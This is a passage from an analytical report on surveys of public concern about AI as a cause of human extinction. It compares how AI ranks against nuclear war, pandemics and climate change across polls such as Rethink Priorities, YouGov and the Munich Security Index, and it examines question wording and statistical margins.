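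In the news experiments, many more people listed AI after seeing a short article or video about its dangers. They may simply not have thought of AI before, but the articles and videos also gave arguments for taking the danger seriously and showed that well-known scientists and business leaders did so. This could have persuaded people who were sceptical and reassured those who were embarrassed to name AI.

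People are probably less afraid of looking silly in these surveys than in an interview, because they type their answers into a web form instead of speaking to someone. Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey provides slight evidence that people hide their fear of AI, because Americans guessed that more people expected AI to cause extinction than said they did. That gap may have other causes, though.

Another possibility, raised by a reader under the same Observatory post, is that a person may know about the danger from AI but consider three other threats more likely. The Observatory would count this person as "unaware", although the question was not about what they had heard of. The post's author replied that this would make little difference, because people see extinction as so improbable that few have three other serious candidates. The British answers make this hard to accept. At least a third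 of the public named each of climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and war, so many people could fill all three spaces before reaching AI.

Even experts who must know the arguments about extinction may not mention it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers gave existential risk as their greatest worry about AI when they could answer in their own words. They were asked about AI rather than causes of extinction, but the result shows that not mentioning a danger is poor evidence that someone doesn't know about it. It may be better evidence that other things concern them more. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested this with an experiment and concluded that, on balance, written answers reflect what is important to people.

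On this evidence, AI's low share seems more likely to come from people not thinking of it, or thinking of more familiar threats first, than from embarrassment. Pollsters could test this by letting people name as many causes as they liked. If AI often came fourth or fifth, the limit of three answers would be lowering its share. They could also ask a separate group what other people would write. If AI were much more common in those answers, embarrassment would become a more plausible explanation.

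## Whether AI deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the CAIS statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Seven weeks earlier, it had estimated that only 4% would pick AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The two results are compatible because people could agree with the statement without choosing between dangers.

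### From a ranking to a claim of equal standing

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement calls for work on reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as its examples. CAIS wanted to make it easier for people to voice their most serious fears about AI and to show how many experts shared them.

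CAIS director Dan Hendrycks told *Fortune* that the main message of a longer statement can get lost and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). But the statement is so short that "alongside" could mean that AI matters just as much as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it should be among the dangers governments work on.

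The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) favoured a strong reading in its publicity. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline, and Hendrycks called for as much effort as the world had put into reducing the nuclear danger. Pollsters used the wording of the statement, so respondents who agreed with it could have had any of the three meanings in mind.

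### The June 2023 survey

Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June, a few days after the statement was published. It recruited them and estimated the views of all American adults in the same way as in April. It asked respondents, in random order, whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it. An estimated 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral, while 58% supported it, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral.

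The similar results suggest that the word "agree" made little difference. They don't rule out that some people simply went along with whatever the pollster put to them, which would raise support as well as agreement. Giving half the sample a statement that AI should *not* be a global priority would have tested this.

Rethink Priorities also asked adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a median answer of 15%, a mean of 26% and a most common answer of about 1%, with 13% of adults saying there was no chance. A few very high answers can pull the mean well above the median.

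People may not have meant these percentages literally. In April, Rethink Priorities estimated that 66% of adults would call extinction from AI "not at all likely" over a period of at most 50 years. If views were about the same in June, at least 16% of adults would both call extinction "not at all likely" and give it a 15% or higher chance. The longer period in the June question could explain some of that overlap, but 15% is high for something a person considers not at all likely. Rethink Priorities suggested that future surveys ask for percentages for several extinction threats, which would show where AI ranks even if people's numbers are too high for every threat.

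Someone who gave a very low percentage could still reasonably agree with the statement. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

expected deaths. Agreement didn't mean that people worried much, either. An estimated 68% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives, hardly different from April.

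### Agreement from 40% to 80%

Other pollsters found very different levels of agreement. YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the British government published before its AI Safety Summit. Noetel, Saeri and Graham surveyed Australians, and Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) surveyed 273 students for *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*.

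| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | American adults | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | American voters | 70% |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | October 2023 | Adults in nine countries | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) |
| Noetel and colleagues | Early 2024 | Australians | 80% |
| Hirabayashi and colleagues | April 2024 | Harvard undergraduates | About 40% |

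The 11-point gap between the first two American polls is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for the gap is about 3.5 points. Voters may differ from other adults, and the answer options also matter. If Rethink Priorities had required the 12% who were neutral to take a side, agreement could have been as high as 71%.

The AI Policy Institute also had a reason to want a high figure. The think tank campaigns for caution on AI and describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns. Its press release was careless in at least one place, giving the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% at the top and 86% further down. None of this shows that the 70% is wrong, but the pollsters behind the 59% explained more fully how they reached it.

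At most 56% of people agreed with the statement in any of the nine countries in the October survey, which included the United States. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that no more than 13% disagreed in any country, half the share of Americans who disagreed in June. At least 31% of people in every country therefore took no side. Germany's low figure of 40% reflects indecision more than opposition, since at least 75% of Germans who took a side agreed (40 ÷ 53), compared with 69% of Americans who took a side in June (59 ÷ 85).

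Noetel and colleagues described their 80% as Australians who wanted AI to be a priority "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. "On par with" is stronger than "alongside", and some of the 80% might not have agreed with it.

The Harvard result is harder to explain. Hirabayashi and colleagues invited every undergraduate to take the survey, received 326 responses and dropped 53 people who failed a reading check. Computer science students were over-represented, and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement, so a more representative sample might have shown even less agreement. Rethink Priorities had found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, but most of that age group still supported the statement, so youth alone can't explain the 40% figure. When the students described their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words, 44 answers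 were about job loss and only 9 about extinction.

### Why people disagreed

To find out why some people rejected the statement, Rethink Priorities put it to 1,101 new American respondents and asked them to explain their answers. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. These are the reasons reported in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*:

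| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no physical form | 1% |

Many who cited other priorities objected to the comparison itself. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who reject the comparison may still want action on AI. Some who denied that AI would cause extinction feared other harms, such as governments using the technology against their own citizens. The 26% who disagreed in the June survey therefore probably included people who considered AI dangerous.

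Rethink Priorities noted that many people treated AI's limits at the time as reason enough not to worry about it yet. One couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Reasoning from AI's current limits works only if AI will stay harmless for a long time, or if people could deal with the danger quickly once it appeared. Since this objection depends on what AI could do in 2023, it may well be less common today.

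Some of those who disagreed seem to have objected partly because they saw other dangers as more immediate. About 8% said both that other priorities mattered more and that AI wasn't a threat yet, the most common pair of reasons. Chance alone would produce about as much overlap (0.36 × 0.22 ≈ 0.08), but most people gave only one reason, so other pairs were rarer than chance would predict. For example, only 1.5% said both that AI would not cause extinction and that it wasn't a threat yet, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

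Among people who disagreed, 43% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half. With about 170 people in each half, the margin of error on this gap is roughly 10 points. The halves were split at age 30, so many people in the older half were in their thirties. Rethink Priorities had not predicted the difference and recommended checking it in a larger sample.

If the difference is real, it helps to explain why people under 30 were the most concerned about AI ending humanity in YouGov's April 2023 poll, yet the youngest adults were the most likely to reject the CAIS statement in June. Young people could be more worried about AI than their elders and still object to giving it the same priority as a danger they consider more urgent.

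The study can't show how common each reason was among Americans in general, because Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample. Applying the study's 36% to the 26% who disagreed in June gives a rough estimate that 9% of adults rejected the statement because of other priorities. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, and may have thought of a reason only when asked.

### Whether leaving out climate change mattered

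CAIS did not mention climate change, but many of those who disagreed with its statement did. They may have felt that the statement left out the most serious danger, in which case adding climate change could have won some of them over. But it could also have increased disagreement, since people who objected to a comparison with nuclear war might object just as much to one with climate change, especially if they thought climate change was the more urgent problem.

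Commenters under *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the statement, were divided over the omission of climate change. One was surprised by it because they thought climate change was the one major risk that the world was handling well, and so a better model for AI than pandemics or nuclear war. Another thought that many people would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change. A third expected the comparison to draw attacks from both sides in the United States, with the left taking it as a sign of not caring enough about climate change and the right as a sign that the danger from AI was equally fake.

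People concerned about climate change also signed the statement, including climate scientists and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. When Meyer asked whether the statement might draw attention away from the climate, McKibben recalled that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and said he hoped people would deal with at least one of these challenges in time.

Pollsters could settle the question with an experiment that randomly gives people the original statement, a version that also mentions climate change, or a version that mentions no other danger. If agreement rose when climate change was added, leaving it out had reduced support. If agreement was highest when no other danger was mentioned, the comparisons had reduced support. Rethink Priorities proposed similar tests of messages with and without other priorities, and with and without the word "extinction".

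Such an experiment would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference when about 60% of people agree, each version needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,500

respondents. The pollsters would also have to look at Democrats and Republicans separately. If mentioning climate change raised agreement by five points in one party and lowered it by five in the other, the overall figure might not move at all.

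### Agreeing with the statement while ranking AI fifth

The statement calls for AI to be "a" global priority, so people could agree with it while believing that nuclear war, climate change and several other dangers were more likely to end humanity. If 59% of adults agreed, and Rethink Priorities' April estimate that 4% would choose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction still held, then at least 55% agreed with the statement but would have chosen another answer. AI Impacts presented the two findings together in its 2023 review.

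Priority also differs from likelihood. A person might think a pandemic more likely than an AI disaster but still give AI the same priority, believing that governments already prepare for pandemics and have done little about AI. Respondents can also agree that AI deserves the same priority without having to give anything up, as with the British question about contingency plans.

AI ranks much lower when people have to weigh it against other political issues, as in Jain's 2026 poll. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks AI low among issues of public interest, and that governments respond more to issues people rank highly.

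Pollsters could test whether people consider AI equal to nuclear war by asking if it deserves a higher, equal or lower priority. They could also ask people to divide a fixed budget among several dangers.

### Repeats in 2025 and 2026

No national pollster appears to have repeated the CAIS question in a poll published in 2025 or 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the one repeat from those years, at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, presented counterarguments. Of about 180 audience members, 89 answered the same questions before and after the talk.

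Before the talk, 93% of them agreed with the statement, and afterwards 96% did, a change of only two or three people. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that people may have felt pressure to agree after hearing the talk. They also say that the high figure is consistent with support having grown as AI advanced. It is equally consistent with no growth, because people who attend a talk about AI causing extinction are probably much more worried than average beforehand.

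The Australian researchers ran a second survey in 2025, with 933 people. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gives no new figure for the CAIS statement but reports answers to questions about trade-offs. Eight in ten Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers are better evidence that people take the danger seriously than agreement with a statement that involves no trade-off. But respondents were weighing AI's risks against its benefits, so the answers don't show whether they would put AI ahead of a pandemic or a nuclear war.

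## The Munich Security Index and risks to one's own country

Pollsters have rarely repeated their questions about the CAIS statement, but the Munich Security Conference has asked people about nearly the same list of dangers every year since 2021. In November 2025, AI ranked 17th of 32 risks in the G7 countries, ahead of the use of nuclear weapons (23rd) and a future pandemic (24th). Both usually rank above AI in polls about extinction. The Munich survey instead covers risks to the respondent's own country, and a risk scores higher if people expect it soon.

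The conference and Kekst CNC also poll Brazil, China, India and South Africa. For the 2026 edition, they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of the eleven countries between 5 and 25 November 2025, using online panels with quotas for gender, age, place of residence, education and income. The list of risks includes hostile countries, terrorism, trade wars and inequality as well as more familiar global threats. AI appears on it as "Autonomous robots/artificial intelligence", and this label has stayed the same since 2021 except for one punctuation mark.

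### From five answers to one score

Respondents rate the overall risk, the damage it would do and their country's preparedness from 0 to 10. For the trend over the next year, they choose one of five answers, from "increase a lot" to "decrease a lot". For timing, they choose one of eight, from "now or in the next few months" to "never likely to happen". The Munich Security Conference converts these last two to the same 0–10 scale without giving the formula. If the eight answers about timing are evenly spaced, "in the next five years", the third answer, counts as

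(8 − 3) ÷ 7 × 10 ≈ 7.1,

and "in the next 30 years", the sixth, as 2.9. Because the index score is twice the sum of the five averages, moving a danger from the next five years to the next 30 would cost it more than eight points out of 100, even if people thought it just as destructive.

Germany shows how much this can matter. Germans gave AI a score of 53 and nuclear weapons 48. The 2026 edition doesn't print the five averages behind each score, so the ones in this example are invented to match the German totals:

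| Average (0–10) | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Expected increase | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Damage | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| How soon | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Lack of preparedness | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Total (of 50) | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Index score | 53 | 48 |

In this example, AI ranks higher although people expect nuclear weapons to do much more damage. The conference's published figures fit this pattern. Among Germans, 55% expected AI to become a major risk within five years, compared with 28% for nuclear weapons. However, 58% rated their country's preparedness for nuclear weapons as low, compared with 31% for AI.

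The conference gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, but this applies to percentages in one country, not to index scores. If respondents' individual scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, the margin for a country's score is

1.96 × 20 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 1.2 points.

Neighbouring risks can easily be closer than that, so a difference of one or two places means little.

### AI's place since 2021

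The conference ranks the risks separately for the G7 and for the other four countries. These are the places in four of the six surveys:

| Fieldwork | Countries | AI | Nuclear weapons | Future pandemic | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (31 risks) | G7 | 29th | 23rd | 6th | 1st |
| | Other four | 23rd | 22nd | 7th | 1st |
| October–November 2023 (32 risks) | G7 | 21st | 15th | 22nd | 6th |
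| | Other four | 21st | 18th | 13th | 1st |
| November 2024 (33 risks) | G7 | 22nd | 15th | 26th | 5th |
| | Other four | 17th | 12th | 13th | 1st |
| November 2025 (32 risks) | G7 | 17th | 23rd | 24th | 6th |
| | Other four | 18th | 26th | 14th | 1st |

AI also ranked low across all the countries taken together in the other two surveys. It was about 27th of 31 risks in the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2021* (2021), based on a survey of about 12,000 people in the same countries and Russia. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2024* (2024) reports that AI rose eight places to 19th in 2023, so it was apparently 27th of 32 in autumn 2022.

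That year's rise in rank came with an increase in concern. In the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2024* (2024), AI's score rose more than that of any other risk except radical Islamic terrorism, concern about which surged after the Hamas attacks on Israel. Concern about AI rose most noticeably in the United Kingdom, where AI reached 15th place. The British government hosted its AI Safety Summit during the polling, so news coverage may have contributed.

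The conference does not print an average score for either group, but it does print one for each country:

| AI's score | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 54 | 56 |
| France | 52 | 55 |
| Canada | 55 | 54 |
| Germany | 59 | 53 |
| United States | 52 | 53 or 58 |
| Italy | 52 | 51 |
| Japan | 53 | 47 |
| Brazil | 55 | 54 |
| South Africa | 53 | 52 |
| India | 43 | 45 |
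| China | 34 | 23 |

(The 2026 edition gives the United States 58 in its table of all countries and 53 on the country's own page. The 2024 scores come from the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025).)

A higher score doesn't always mean a higher rank. AI scored 45 in India and 53 in Germany, but it tied for tenth of 32 risks in India and for 18th in Germany, because Indians gave most risks lower scores than Germans did. AI's score of 23 in China likewise doesn't show that it matters less to people there than other dangers do, since nearly every risk scored low. The conference also warns that respondents in autocracies may not feel free to say what they think.

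China also accounts for the whole fall in AI's average score across the four countries outside the G7, from about 46 to 44. The average across the other three stayed at 50.

### The claim of twelve places in five years

Between November 2021 and November 2025, AI rose twelve places in the G7 ranking, from 29th to 17th, and five places in the other four countries, from 23rd to 18th. Brandsit's *New threat hierarchy* (2026), a trade report on the index, incorrectly describes the twelve-place rise as one "in the overall ranking" over five years.

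Among the 30 risks listed in both years, AI still rose twelve places in the G7, from 28th to 16th, so changes to the list didn't create the rise. Since November 2021, the pollsters have dropped the coronavirus pandemic and added energy supply disruption and divisions among major global powers.

The twelve risks that AI passed include a future pandemic and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A future pandemic ranked sixth in November 2021, when COVID-19 was still spreading, and had fallen below AI by 2023. AI passed the three kinds of weapons, Iran and divisions among Western powers only in the latest survey.

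AI's climb over those last five places had little to do with concern about AI itself. Its average score across the G7 was 54 in November 2024 and 53 a year later, whichever of the two American figures is right. The score for nuclear weapons fell by 6 to 17 points in every G7 country, perhaps partly because concern about Russia also fell in all the countries surveyed. AI therefore moved ahead of nuclear weapons because people became less worried about nuclear weapons, and a new nuclear crisis could reverse the order even if concern about AI stayed the same.

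The earlier surveys show how quickly that could happen. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2023* (2023) reports that weapons of mass destruction rose significantly among people's concerns after Russia invaded Ukraine, as they did in YouGov's British polls. Russia itself rose from 15th to first among perceived risks in the G7 within a year.

### Cyberattacks and the environment

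Climate change, extreme weather and the destruction of natural habitats were the top three risks in the G7 in November 2021. Four years later, climate change had fallen to sixth, extreme weather to fourth and habitat destruction to ninth. Cyberattacks had risen from fourth to first, an economic or financial crisis from seventh to second, and enemy disinformation from twelfth to third.

The conference notes that people have come to see environmental risks as less imminent while political and economic crises have dominated the news. That change in perception alone would lower the scores of environmental risks, even if people still expected the same damage.

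AI could contribute to both cyberattacks and disinformation. Someone who fears that criminals will use AI to break into a power grid could give a high rating to cyberattacks, to AI or to both. The index can't show how much of the concern about cyberattacks and disinformation is also concern about AI, so AI's rank may understate how often people worry about its misuse.

Press reports have also misread the scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference* (2026) reports Germany's index score of 75 for cyberattacks as the percentage of Germans who identified them as one of their country's most serious risks. Respondents were not asked to pick the most serious risks. The closest percentage in the index is the 73% of Germans who expected cyberattacks to happen or become a major risk within five years.

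In Brazil, China, India and South Africa combined, climate change has ranked first in every survey since November 2021. In the latest one, extreme weather was second, rising inequality third, cyberattacks eighth and AI 18th. Within the group, environmental risks lead in Brazil and India, while South Africans put an economic crisis and inequality first. In China the top two are the United States and trade wars, followed by a future pandemic. AI's rank in each country may therefore differ from its rank for the group.

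The G7 countries differ as well. Italians still ranked extreme weather and climate change first in 2025. In the United States, climate change ranked 21st in 2023. Kekst CNC found a stark gap between Democrats and Republicans, as YouGov did when it asked about extinction.

### Why the order differs from extinction rankings

No other survey covered so far has asked about AI and the main global threats together so regularly in so many countries. Readers can also use the index's published scores to tell whether a rise in AI's rank comes from more concern about AI or less concern about other risks.

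But this order doesn't show which threats people think are most likely to cause extinction. When YouGov surveyed nine countries about human extinction in August 2025, nuclear war led AI by at least 37 points in all of them. Six of those countries are in the G7, where AI ranked above nuclear weapons in the Munich survey three months later. Opinion is unlikely to have reversed that quickly. The two surveys measure different things, and people can consistently believe that nuclear war is the most likely way for humanity to end and that AI will cause their own country more trouble in the next few years.

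The wording of the nuclear item widens the difference. The conference asks about "use of nuclear weapons by an aggressor", which could mean a single bomb on a battlefield, while YouGov asks about nuclear war. A Canadian or Italian might also doubt that an aggressor would target their country, and so give the risk a low rating even if they consider it catastrophic for the world. Job losses or fraud from AI, by contrast, could affect every country in the survey.

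The index also differs from an extinction ranking because it includes preparedness. A country can be badly prepared for a danger that would kill few people, and poor preparedness raises the danger's score as much as an equal increase in expected damage would. A ranking based only on the damage question would be closer to an extinction ranking, but people would still be thinking of their own country and might give the top rating to a disaster that most of its population survived.

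Age differences also need careful interpretation. In the 2023 survey, people over 65 gave climate change a score of 70, while those aged 18 to 24 gave it 56. In YouGov's American poll of August 2025, young people were almost twice as likely as the oldest group to choose climate change as a cause of extinction. The surveys covered different countries, which could explain part of this contrast, but older people may also give higher ratings to national risks in general. If so, they could score climate change higher than young people do and still rank it lower. That may explain why, as the Munich Security Conference's partner Kekst CNC reported in 2026, younger adults in the G7 prioritise climate and inequality, while older adults focus more on cyber threats and Russia.

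## Whether AI rose in the ranking after 2023

Saying that AI has climbed the ranking of catastrophic threats may mean that more people fear it, that more people choose it as a likely cause of extinction, or that it has overtaken other threats. Americans have grown more concerned about extinction from AI since late 2024, and more of them now name AI when they aren't given a list to choose from. But AI's clearest gain in an extinction ranking came before mid-2023, and no later poll shows it moving further up. The latest extinction ranking dates from September 2025, so it can't reflect the growth in concern during 2026.

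### Six repeated questions

To show a trend, pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI is rare because most surveys cover a single point in time. For example, Americans rated fifteen risks in 2018, but nobody appears to have published a repeat, so those ratings can't be used as the start of a trend.

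The most useful American series on extinction is from YouGov (2026), which has asked people at least six times how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The table lists these with the other repeated questions, and a dash means there is no published figure.

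| Repeated question | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US: concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46% | 36% | 37%, then 43% | 45% |
| Rethink Priorities, US: worry about AI at least a fair amount | – | 28%, then 32% | slightly below 44% | 44% | – |
| Pew Research Center, US: more concerned than excited | 37%, then 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, US: name AI without a list | 7% | 12% | 15% | 24% | 34% |
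| YouGov, Britain: choose AI among up to three causes of extinction | 7%, joint seventh of ten | 17%, fifth or sixth of eleven | – | 9–16%, place unpublished | – |
| Munich index, G7 countries: AI's place | 29th of 31 | 21st of 32 | 22nd of 33 | 17th of 32 | – |

Only the British list and the Munich index compare AI with other threats. The other three measures track fear of AI by itself, and they show it growing at different times. Pew's figure rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed flat since. Rethink Priorities' figure kept rising into 2024, while YouGov's fell before it recovered.

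### Concern about extinction fell, then recovered

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. MarketingProfs gives a figure of 36% for late 2024. The share was 37% in YouGov's March 2025 poll and had risen to 43% by late June (YouGov, 2025). It was 45% in the latest poll with a published national figure, which surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026.

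Measured from late 2024, concern rose nine points. Measured from April 2023, it didn't rise at all. The nine-point rise has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,110 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 1,099) ≈ 0.041,

or about 5 points after allowing for weighting, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ten-point fall before it is also too large to be chance. YouGov took its 2023 readings soon after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and may have caught a temporary peak.

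The comparison with 2023 is less reliable than the one with 2025 because the rest of the questionnaire changed. YouGov's first poll had only three questions. In April 2026 the extinction question was the last of 30 that YouGov published, after questions about deepfakes, job losses, harmful weapons and the use of deadly force, which may have made some respondents more worried. The March 2025 and April 2026 polls had many questions in common, so the eight-point rise between them is easier to trust.

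More people were also unsure in April 2026 (18%) than in the first 2023 poll (13%). Among those who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in 2023, 43% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026.

General unease about AI doesn't seem to explain the rise since March 2025. In both polls, 54% of Americans felt cautious about advances in AI and 47% felt concerned. The share who thought AI had already surpassed human intelligence, or was likely to, fell from 60% to 54%. But the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% to 46%. Some people apparently became more concerned about extinction without coming to expect AI to surpass human intelligence, perhaps because they were thinking of humans misusing AI.

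By September 2026 the change had become partisan. YouGov found that concern had risen 19 points since 2023 among liberals but had not risen among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their change alone would add nearly five points to the national figure, putting it above its 2023 level unless moderates had become less concerned.

In February and March, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. The party gap was larger by late September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

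### Worry in daily life

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 28% of American adults worried at least a fair amount about AI in their daily lives. In its early 2025 survey of about 5,600 people, the estimate was 44%. Most of that increase had happened by the summer of 2024. Between then and early 2025, the share worrying "a fair amount" rose only from 27% to 29%, and the share worrying "only a little bit" fell from 41% to 37%.

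Rethink Priorities also expresses the change as a probability of superiority, the chance that a random person from one survey reports more worry than a random person from another. Ties normally count as half, so 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.59 for early 2025 compared with April 2023, but only 0.51 compared with the summer of 2024.

The 0.59 should be read as a modest rise in worry across the whole population between 2023 and 2025. Rethink Priorities takes it to mean that 59% of adults would report more worry in 2025 than in 2023. That is too strong, because two people picked at random, one from each year, will often give the same answer, and half of those ties count towards the 0.59.

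Daily worry therefore rose over almost the same period in which concern about extinction fell. Both can happen because Rethink Priorities' question on daily worry covers every kind of harm, so people can worry much more about other harms without thinking extinction any more likely. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18% of Americans were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while between 37% and 63% were very concerned about each of fifteen other harms, such as deepfakes and the loss of privacy.

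Rethink Priorities thought that worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, but that a major event or progress the public could easily see might increase it again. Its series ends in early 2025, so we can't tell from it whether the news of 2026 had that effect.

### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower development of advanced AI. Several pollsters asked Americans about the danger from AI that month.

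Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 17% who called this outcome "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

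"Terrified" is an exaggeration, because the 63% includes everyone who saw a moderate risk, and a person can see a moderate risk of something that might happen "eventually" without being frightened by it now. On the pace of development, 48% preferred a pause, but 31% wanted companies to keep building more advanced systems because of the benefits.

Quinnipiac University asked about future AI systems that could potentially threaten human survival, and found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This 73% total is 28 points higher than YouGov's figure from April, but that doesn't mean concern rose by 28 points in under six months. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, while 18% of YouGov's were unsure. Leaving these people out of both polls narrows the gap to about 20 points. The wording could account for much of the rest, because "potentially threaten" is much weaker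 than YouGov's "cause the end of the human race".

*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 18 September) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is an even lower threshold, since an AI system could harm many people without threatening humanity's survival.

The reported results of all three polls cover only AI, so they don't show how it ranks against other threats. The 30 questions YouGov published from its April 2026 poll don't show this either, because none of them asks about nuclear war, pandemics or climate change as rival dangers. High concern about AI is weak evidence of a high ranking, as polls in Britain show. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Four months earlier, no more than 16% of Britons had chosen AI when they could pick up to three likely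 causes of extinction.

In March 2023, Public First asked Americans about seven dangers, and AI ranked sixth for worry. Public First could provide the missing comparison by asking the same questions again, which would show whether AI had overtaken any of the other dangers.

The September figures may also fall over time. YouGov's series dropped ten points in the twenty months after the open letter of 2023, and the 2026 polls also followed widely reported warnings. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, so the warnings don't seem to have turned people against AI in general. They may have had more effect on views of the danger to humanity, but Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for that question.

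### Choosing AI and passing other threats

The share of respondents choosing AI on the British list more than doubled between early 2022 and mid-2023, but in August 2025 it was no higher than 16% in any of the nine countries YouGov surveyed, including Britain. AI ranked fifth of eleven in the United States that August (YouGov, 2025), but YouGov doesn't appear to have published earlier American results for the same question. AI came last of five in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, but the difference isn't evidence that AI rose, because that survey used a different list and let respondents choose only one threat.

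The Existential Risk Observatory's series seems to contradict the British one. The share of Americans who name AI as a threat without being shown a list nearly tripled between April 2023 and 2026, from 12% to 34%. Timing may explain part of the difference, because 10 of those 22 points came after December 2025, and YouGov's latest published list is from before then.

Answers to the two questions could also diverge over the same period, because heavy news coverage can bring AI to mind without changing how dangerous people think it is. AI could have become more familiar as a possible cause of extinction while most people still considered nuclear war and climate change more likely.

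AI gained places in the Munich index in the G7 countries after 2023, but mainly because scores for other risks, such as nuclear weapons, fell. The index also takes into account how soon people expect a risk to cause harm. As AI spreads through workplaces and schools, people may expect its harms sooner, which would raise its score even if they thought extinction no more likely. A rise in the index is therefore weak evidence that people rank AI higher as an extinction threat.

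### No extinction ranking from 2026

The British evidence supports a rise of one or two places by mid-2023 and no clear rise since. This finding could already be out of date, because the existing rankings predate the latest rise recorded by the Observatory and the alarm of September 2026. No survey published in 2026 appears to rank AI beside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as a cause of extinction, and the latest Munich fieldwork is from November 2025.

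A rough calculation gives some idea of how far AI might have moved. The Observatory's share grew from 24% in December 2025 to 34% in 2026, or by a factor of about 1.4. If AI's share on YouGov's American list had grown by the same factor from its August 2025 level, it would be

16% × 34 ÷ 24 ≈ 23%,

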